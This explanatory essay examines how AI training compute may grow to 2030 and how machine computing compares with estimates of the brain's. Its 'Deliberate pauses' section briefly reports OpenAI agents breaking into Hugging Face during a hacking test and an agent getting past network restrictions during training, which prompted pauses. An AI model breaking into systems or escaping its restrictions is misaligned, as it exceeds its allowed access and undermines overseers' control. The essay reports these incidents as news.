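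If a company built a site in 2.1 years, trained a model on it for six months and only then ordered a site ten times as large, its compute would grow tenfold every 2.6 years, or 2.4-fold a year. At fivefold annual growth, compute grows tenfold in 17 months. Companies have avoided this slowdown by starting the next site before they know how the last one performs, which makes a mistake much more expensive.

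### A growing share of the world's chips

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI could outgrow the industry because it started with a small share. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had an estimated 15 to 20 per cent of the AI compute in operation. Those two companies, xAI, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta probably had less than half between them. Cloud customers, recommendation systems and smaller AI developers used most of the rest.

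A laboratory can therefore expand its computing capacity without anyone making more chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic about 300,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 alone without adding to the world's total computing capacity.

In Epoch AI's example, the two companies have 20 per cent of the world's compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold. Their share rises by a third each year, to 27 per cent after one year, 47 per cent after three and 84 per cent after five. In the sixth year they would need more compute than the world has. If four or five laboratories expanded this way, they would reach the limit sooner.

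After that, a laboratory's compute could grow fourfold a year only if the whole industry's did. Chip performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year, so the industry's spending would have to rise 2.7-fold annually. AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 per cent of world output. At that rate, it would reach about 7 per cent of today's output after two years and 19 per cent after three. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

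Developers can also enlarge training runs by giving the final run a larger share of their chips. By the rough calculation earlier, a run of 5×10^26 FLOP would have taken about 5 per cent of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Using all of it would allow a run 20 times as large, equivalent to less than two years of growth at fivefold a year. That would leave nothing for experiments or customers, so the practical increase is much smaller.

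Finance is already tightening. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point, companies have to borrow, sell shares or spend their reserves. But Epoch AI's study of Anthropic in August found that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, and investors will lend a great deal to a company growing that fast.

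### Training steps that have to wait

Adding chips shortens a training run only if they can share the work. Some of the work must be done in order, because each training step starts from the parameters from the previous step, and each layer within a step needs the output of the layer before it. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a three-month run could become before this constraint prevented further growth.

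Their absolute limit depends on how short a training step can be. On an A100, they found that even a tiny matrix multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds, and they doubled this to allow for network delays. A model with 100 blocks of layers has to do at least 400 multiplications in sequence, 200 in the forward pass and 200 in the backward pass. At 9 microseconds each, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips the developer uses.

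About 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, the model could train on 8.8×10^15 tokens, which would suit a model with 440 trillion parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that training run would take about 2×10^31 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this limit the latency wall. Current runs are far below it, since a step in Llama 3's training took several seconds.

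Efficiency starts to fall much earlier, at about 2×10^28 FLOP for dense models on H100s. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph define this threshold as the point where utilisation drops below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain. To use more chips, the software has to split the matrices into smaller blocks, which need more data for each operation, and eventually the chips are idle much of the time because the data arrives too slowly. Larger runs are still possible, but each chip contributes less.

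Developers could avoid smaller blocks by processing more text in each step. Larger steps give a more accurate estimate of how to adjust the parameters, but with diminishing returns. In the formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use,

progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ tokens per step)

At the critical batch size, each training step makes half the maximum possible progress. Doubling the number of tokens in the batch raises this to two-thirds, so each step makes 33 per cent more progress but uses twice the computing.

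The limits depend heavily on how the critical batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume it rises with the sixth root of training compute, so a hundredfold larger run could use batches only 2.2 times as large. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found growth close to the cube root, which would allow batches 4.6 times as large. With cube-root growth, the efficiency threshold moves from 2×10^28 to 3×10^33 FLOP, beyond the original latency wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic.

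Better networks would also raise the threshold, to 4×10^29 FLOP if every H100 could communicate with every other at the speed of the links inside a server, and to 5×10^31 FLOP if all delays were also ten times shorter.

The baseline may be too strict for two reasons. Llama 3 used up to 16.8 million tokens per step, about four times the figure in the simple calculation. Both limits grow with the square of the number of tokens per step, so the latency wall would move to about 4×10^32 FLOP for a model of the same depth. Nvidia has also gone from linking eight GPUs in a server to 72 in a rack, although the newer chips also need data faster. However, the model behind these limits leaves out hardware failures, which become a serious problem with so many chips.

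If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest run would reach 2×10^28 FLOP in late 2027 and 2×10^31 in early 2032. Funding may well run out between those dates. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over $1 trillion at September 2024 GPU rental prices.

### Training across several sites

A company that can't get 9 gigawatts in one place could train one model at several smaller sites, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that single campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support training runs of 10^28 to 3×10^29 FLOP by 2030. A network of sites across the United States could draw on 2 to 45 gigawatts and support runs of 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 FLOP if the connections between them were fast enough.

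The simplest method is data parallelism, with a full copy of the model at each site. After every step, the sites exchange their proposed adjustments, one number for each parameter. With two sites, each has to receive

bytes per second = parameters × bytes per number ÷ seconds per step

For a model like Llama 3 405B, with two bytes per number and a step of about seven seconds, this comes to 116 gigabytes a second, or roughly 0.9 terabits. That is modest, about the combined network bandwidth of two or three GPUs in a modern cluster. With many sites, each would have to receive nearly twice as much.

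Larger runs need much more bandwidth because they have more parameters and less time for each step. A three-month run of 10^28 FLOP would suit a model with about 9 trillion parameters. At 16.8 million tokens per step, each step would last about 0.7 seconds and each site would have to receive around 200 terabits a second. Using four times as many tokens per step would cut this to 50 terabits a second. The sites could also take several steps between exchanges, but their copies of the model would drift apart and might learn less well.

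Distance matters less at this scale. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, a small part of a 0.7-second step. Near the latency wall, a whole step takes 3.6 milliseconds, so sites that far apart couldn't work together in this way.

### Deliberate pauses

A developer may also decide not to use the compute it has. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks.

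In September, an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped that run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with access to tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

A short pause in training barely affects the long-run trend. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises only about 6 per cent in two weeks. The chips need not sit idle during a pause either, since a company can use them to serve customers. But an open-ended pause could slow growth more than any shortage of chips, and estimates based on the size of data centres would not account for it.

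### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI's November 2026 summary of AI trends says that growth in compute appears set to continue through 2030, but its articles on lead times and on the laboratories' share of chips predict a slowdown. The table compares these forecasts as growth rates. It starts from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP in July 2025 and projects the largest training run at the end of 2030.

| Growth per year | What it assumes | Largest run, FLOP |
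|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | the trend since 2020 continues | 3.5×10^30 |
| 3.6-fold | training runs stop getting longer | 6×10^29 |
| 2.5-fold | runs grow only as fast as chip sales | 8×10^28 |
| 1.5-fold | spending stays flat and chips keep improving | 4×10^27 |

The best-known forecast of continued growth, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, found that training runs of up to 2×10^29 FLOP could be technically feasible by 2030, as The Decoder reported. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. The 9-gigawatt machine projected by Pilz and colleagues could perform 1.6×10^29 FLOP in 8.6 months at 35 per cent utilisation, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. Training compute would need to grow only threefold a year from Grok 4 to reach 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, so even Epoch AI's forecast allows for a considerable slowdown from the fivefold rate.

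Training compute looks more likely to grow 2.5- to 3-fold a year than fivefold for the rest of the decade. Longer runs, a larger share of the world's chips and a larger share of each company's own chips have all helped training compute grow faster than chip production, but none of these can increase indefinitely. The largest sites have already exceeded a careful extrapolation made in 2025, which is the main reason to doubt this forecast. If AI revenue keeps rising as fast as Anthropic's did in early 2026, spending could grow by more than 70 per cent a year and delay the slowdown.

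## What peak flops can and cannot say about matching a brain

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. Roadrunner had already reached that speed in May 2008, but no program of the time could hold a sensible conversation or reliably name the objects in a photograph.

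Strictly speaking, this doesn't refute Carlsmith. He claims that a suitable program could exist, and nobody in 2008 had one. Repeated failures to find such a program can't disprove his claim, although finding one would prove it. He is also unsure of the figure. He mainly estimated how much arithmetic it would take to imitate the brain's mechanisms closely enough to match its abilities. He found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 below 10 per cent.

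Roadrunner does refute a cruder idea, that a machine with a brain's rating will soon do what a brain does.

### Flops and synapses

*Grow the Program?*, an article from Los Alamos, starts its estimate with the 10 billion neurons in the human visual cortex. Each connects to about 10,000 others through synapses and fires about 10 times a second. Counting one floating-point operation each time a signal crosses a synapse gives 10^10 × 10^4 × 10 = 10^15 FLOP/s, or one petaflop/s, for the visual cortex alone.

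Every number in that calculation is disputable. In a standard model of a small patch of cortex, neurons fire about 3 times a second, which would cut the result to a third. Nothing in the brain corresponds to a flop, so someone also has to choose how many operations to count for imitating a synaptic event. Choosing 100 instead of one would raise the result to 10^17.

Flops also differ in precision, and Carlsmith's definition covers both FP64 and FP4. Nvidia's Rubin chip peaks at 35 petaflop/s in FP4 and 0.033 petaflop/s in FP64. By his central estimate, one chip therefore has the computing power of 35 brains in FP4 or a thirtieth of a brain in FP64. Synapses are noisy, so low-precision formats may well be good enough, but nobody has shown that four bits would be enough for everything.

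### Memory and traffic

Carlsmith deliberately assumes that a computer has enough memory and communication to keep its arithmetic units busy, an assumption that fails badly for Roadrunner. He warns readers not to infer from his estimates which real computers could match a brain.

The visual cortex in the Los Alamos calculation has 10^14 synapses. Storing the strength of each one in four bytes would take 400 terabytes, and Roadrunner had about 100 terabytes of memory. At 10^15 synaptic events a second, the machine would also have to fetch 4,000 terabytes a second, about 13 times what its Cell chips could read from memory. A program can avoid these limits by using the same strengths for many neurons, as image-recognition models do, but then it no longer represents each synapse separately.

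Memory has since grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) lists 23,536 chips in JUPITER, each with 96 gigabytes of fast memory and another 120 gigabytes attached to its ordinary processor. JUPITER therefore has about 5,000 terabytes of memory, some 50 times as much as Roadrunner had, but is about 1,000 times as fast on HPL. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whom Carlsmith cites, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the synapses of a simulated brain. He didn't have that much, so his program regenerated the connections at every time step.

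Data movement also takes most of the time in small simulations. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated the standard patch of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, on Graphcore chips, which place fast memory beside every core. Four chips ran the model 22.7 times faster than real time, a record. Eight chips had twice the peak flops but reached at most 15.6 times real time. Updating the neurons took the smallest share of the time.

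### A lifetime of learning

The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is for running a finished brain, and a brain takes years to learn what it knows. At that speed, 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) comes to

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

Roadrunner was in service for less than five years. If it had spent all that time training one model at its HPL speed, it would have completed about 1.6×10^23 FLOP, or a sixth of the total.

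Training an AI model can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition model that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

The largest training runs have long since passed 10^24 FLOP. Apertus used nearly 7 times that much, GPT-4 about 20 times and Grok 4 an estimated 500 times. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, a human brain's lifetime total is 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. The lifetime total would exceed Grok 4's only at the much higher rates that Carlsmith considers unlikely.

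Yet these models need far more examples than people do. Someone who heard 20,000 words a day for 32 years would hear about 230 million. Llama 3 405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as many. People also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, and evolution has already shaped the brain they start with, so the comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently they learn. Even so, present training methods probably get much less out of each word than the brain does.

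### The missing program

The Los Alamos team hoped to use Roadrunner to find out whether scaling up alone would make neural networks for vision as accurate as people. Bettencourt, a scientist on the project, said the machine made this test possible for the first time. One of the team's programs, PetANNet, was a neural network that passed information in one direction, from the image to the answer. On a workstation, it took 38 seconds to process a small black-and-white picture, and a version scaled up to human size would have needed about a day for a million-pixel colour image. Roadrunner was fast enough to run the larger version in real time. According to the article, the main difficulty would be teaching the network, which needed a training set as large and varied as possible.

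That was a good guess. AlexNet, which came four years later, took about 5×10^17 FLOP to train. This would have taken 22 minutes at the 0.374 petaflop/s that the plasma program VPIC sustained on Roadrunner. The machine was fast enough in 2008, but the 1.2 million labelled images used to train AlexNet weren't available, and few researchers then believed that training a deep network on so many would work.

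A similar calculation gives the best argument for estimates like Carlsmith's. Beam, the 2026 language model with 501 billion parameters, would fit in about a terabyte of memory at two bytes per parameter, and it needs about 4.7×10^10 FLOP to produce a token. Roadrunner could in principle have run it at thousands of tokens a second if programmers had divided the work well, but training it there would have taken about a century.

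A petaflop machine was probably enough to write passable essays and computer programs, but in 2008 nobody knew what software to run on it. This makes the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain look less fanciful than it did when Roadrunner was new, though it doesn't show that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for everything a brain does, such as controlling a body or learning a new job in a few weeks.

### What brain simulations have shown

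Another approach is to simulate the brain's wiring. The table lists some of the largest or most detailed attempts, with the small patch of cortex for comparison. A "point" neuron is a unit that adds up its inputs and fires, sending out a pulse called a spike, when the total passes a threshold. A neuron with compartments has a branching shape divided into pieces, and the computer calculates the voltage in each one.

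| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PetaVision, Roadrunner (2008) | over 1 billion | trillions | spiking units | not given |
| IBM's "cat-scale" model (2009) | 1.6 billion | 9 trillion | point | minutes |
| Random network, K computer (2013) | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | point | 40 minutes |
| Macaque visual areas, 32 GPUs (2025) | 4.1 million | 24 billion | point | 15 seconds |
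| Mouse cortex, Fugaku (2025) | about 9 million | 26 billion | hundreds of compartments | 32 seconds |
| CerebroSim, LineShine (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | point | not given |
| Patch of cortex, 4 Graphcore chips (2026) | 77,000 | 300 million | point | 0.04 seconds |

PetaVision, a model of the human visual system, reached 1.144 petaflop/s in single precision on Roadrunner, according to *Los Alamos Supercomputer Remains Fastest in World* (2008), which said this opened the door to "human-like cognitive performance". The run only demonstrated speed, at 39 per cent of the machine's single-precision peak. Later versions did useful but more ordinary work, including image classification and sound analysis, according to New Mexico Consortium's *Neuromorphic Computing*.

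IBM's researchers announced in 2009 that their simulation exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex. Henry Markram, who led a rival project in Switzerland, publicly objected that the comparison was misleading because IBM's neurons were points, without the branches and ion channels of real cells. He was right that the number of neurons in a simulation is weak evidence that it resembles a brain. His own team's model, published in 2015, was more detailed, but it took more than 80 researchers and covered only a tiny region of a rat's cortex, Scientific American reported.

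The K computer's run was a test of capacity. RIKEN (2013), the Japanese institute that operated the machine, said that the neurons were connected at random and that nobody expected the simulation to reveal anything new about the brain. Markus Diesmann, who led the work, predicted that exascale machines would be able to simulate the whole brain's network, and he hoped to see such machines within a decade (Dice, *Supercomputer Launches World's Largest Neuronal Network Simulation*, 2013). Frontier passed an exaflop in 2022.

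*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a run of the predicted size, which simulated as many neurons as a human brain has on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes. The run sustained 24.4 petaflop/s, about 1.1 per cent of those nodes' FP64 peak and close to LineShine's score on HPCG, the test limited by memory. The program sends spikes in messages that average 357 bytes, while network links work best with messages of several thousand bytes. To save memory, it regenerates synapses from a random seed when it needs them, much as Izhikevich's did. This works only if the synapses never change, so the simulation can't learn.

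The evidence that JUPITER can run a simulation on this scale is weaker. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) simulated at most 230 million neurons, using 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian machine, and extrapolated to 20 billion. Futurism nevertheless reported in January 2026 that researchers had shown a network of 20 billion neurons could run on JUPITER.

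The mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku has far fewer neurons but much more detail. It covers 86 brain regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 petaflop/s. Simulating one second of cortical activity takes 32 seconds at that speed, or 2.3×10^17 FLOP. Scaling by the number of neurons, a human brain in the same detail would need about 2×10^21 FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's central estimate. The main scientific question behind the estimates is whether a brain's abilities depend on that detail, and researchers can answer it with a simulation only if the simulation does something a brain can do.

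So far the big cortical and whole-brain models have reproduced the brain's patterns of activity but not its abilities. Language models can do far more, even though they resemble the brain much less. The macaque model simulates the resting brain activity of a lightly anaesthetised monkey. Feng and colleagues compared normal firing with an epileptic pattern in 5,638 of their simulated neurons. Anton Arkhipov, one of the leaders of the Fugaku project, told GeekWire that its model lacks plasticity (the brain's ability to change its own connections), neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons respond) and detailed sensory input. He also cautioned that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or wrong.

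### Moravec and Kurzweil

Long before any of these simulations, forecasters used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when human-level AI would arrive. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to match that by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used an estimate of 10^16 operations a second in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected that much computing power to be available in supercomputers by about 2010 and for $1,000 by about 2020, and he expected a machine to be able to pass for human in conversation by 2029.

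Moravec's hardware dates were too cautious. Roadrunner cost about $120 million, so $10 million bought nearly 10^14 FLOP/s in 2008. In 2020, Carlsmith listed a V100 at about 10^14 FLOP/s for about $10,000. That is 10^13 FLOP/s for $1,000, which Moravec had expected ten years later. Kurzweil's supercomputer forecast was fairly accurate, as the K computer passed 10^16 FLOP/s in late 2011. His forecast for $1,000 of hardware was too high by a factor of about a thousand at the V100's price.

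Neither Kurzweil nor Moravec thought hardware was the whole problem. Carlsmith notes that Kurzweil gave software its own chapter, and that Moravec thought computer power set the pace. If Moravec was right, a machine with ten times his figure should have brought human-level AI closer within a few years. The first systems that seemed to have general ability appeared more than a decade later, and developers used far more than 10^13 FLOP/s to train them.

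### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the foundation Open Philanthropy, addressed the learning problem in her 2020 "biological anchors" forecast, which estimated the compute needed to train a human-level AI instead of the speed needed to run one. Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast's record in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses, or anchors. Some started from the brain's computing speed and varied how long a task the AI would have to learn to plan, from seconds to years. The most extreme counted the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution, more than 10^40 FLOP. She then projected how quickly developers' effective compute would grow, counting better training methods as well as more hardware. The waiting time is

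years = log(compute needed ÷ compute available) ÷ log(growth per year)

Her forecast centred on the 2050s. A 2023 update by Tom Davidson, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, gave 2043.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method. According to Alexander, he distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 at any price but many people could in 1920. He also argued that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra thought, because either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find better ones in the meantime. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that the elaborate model depended on one or two weak assumptions, chiefly that Moore's law would continue.

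Alexander replies that no new approach has displaced deep learning and that Cotra came close on spending and hardware prices. Her serious error was underestimating how fast training methods would improve. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year. She lowered the rate to about 1.3-fold because researchers had been working directly on that benchmark and might make slower progress on general AI. Epoch AI's estimate is threefold. Nostalgebraist had also criticised her estimate, almost as an aside.

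Combined with smaller errors, this meant effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Alexander puts the gap to close at about twelve orders of magnitude. That takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold, so the date moves from about 2042 to 2032. John Crox, who put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's fuller model, got 2030.

By the same formula, if the brain estimate were a thousand times too low, the date would slip by only about five years at the slower growth rate and three at the faster one. An error in the growth rate, however, affects every year of the forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the related criticism that using single values for such rates had made Cotra overconfident.

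The defence of Cotra is partly persuasive, because she expected capability to rise with compute when many people doubted it, and it did. But Alexander's main evidence for the corrected date is that it matches what people in the field now expect, and their expectations are partly based on the same trends. The anchors will remain untested until someone builds the kind of AI that Cotra was forecasting. Yudkowsky's claim that AI would arrive before the 2050s looks strong, but events have given less support to his objection to the method.

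### Twenty watts

Brains still seem far more energy-efficient than supercomputers, but if a brain is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s, most of the gap has closed since Roadrunner. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Playing Off Each Other* compared Roadrunner's 2.341 megawatts with the brain's 20 to 30 watts, a ratio of about 100,000. Colossus 2 uses about 830 watts of IT power per petaflop/s of BF16 peak. A Rubin chip uses about 50 watts per petaflop/s in FP4, two or three times what the brain uses.

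Every problem with the flop estimate also affects these ratios, so it is better to compare the energy used for particular tasks. The table assumes that a brain uses 20 watts and that a person takes 20 minutes to write a 500-token answer. The estimate for the small patch of cortex divides the brain's energy equally among 86 billion neurons.

| Task | Brain | Machine | Machine's energy ÷ brain's |
|---|---|---|---|
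| One arithmetic operation | 20 joules, at one a second | 2.3×10^-9 joules (Roadrunner) | 1 ÷ 9 billion |
| Writing a 500-token answer | 24,000 joules | 21 joules (H100 shared by 300 users) | 1 ÷ 1,100 |
| One second of activity in 77,000 neurons | 0.000018 joules | 12.6 joules (4 Graphcore chips) | 700,000 |
| Learning, 32 years or one training run | 5.6 megawatt-hours | 310 gigawatt-hours (Grok 4, estimated) | 56,000 |

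The machine does best at arithmetic, which it was designed for, and worst at imitating neurons, a task that favors the brain by definition. The figure for writing assumes a 30-billion-parameter model under ideal conditions. With only one user, the same chip would use about 6,000 joules, and long reasoning before the answer would add more. The Graphcore figure from Schöfmann and colleagues leaves out the host computer.

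The learning comparison also depends on how many people use the model. A developer can train a model once and then copy it as often as it likes, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. By these figures, training Grok 4 took as much energy as the brains of 56,000 people use in 32 years, and a popular model has many more than 56,000 users.
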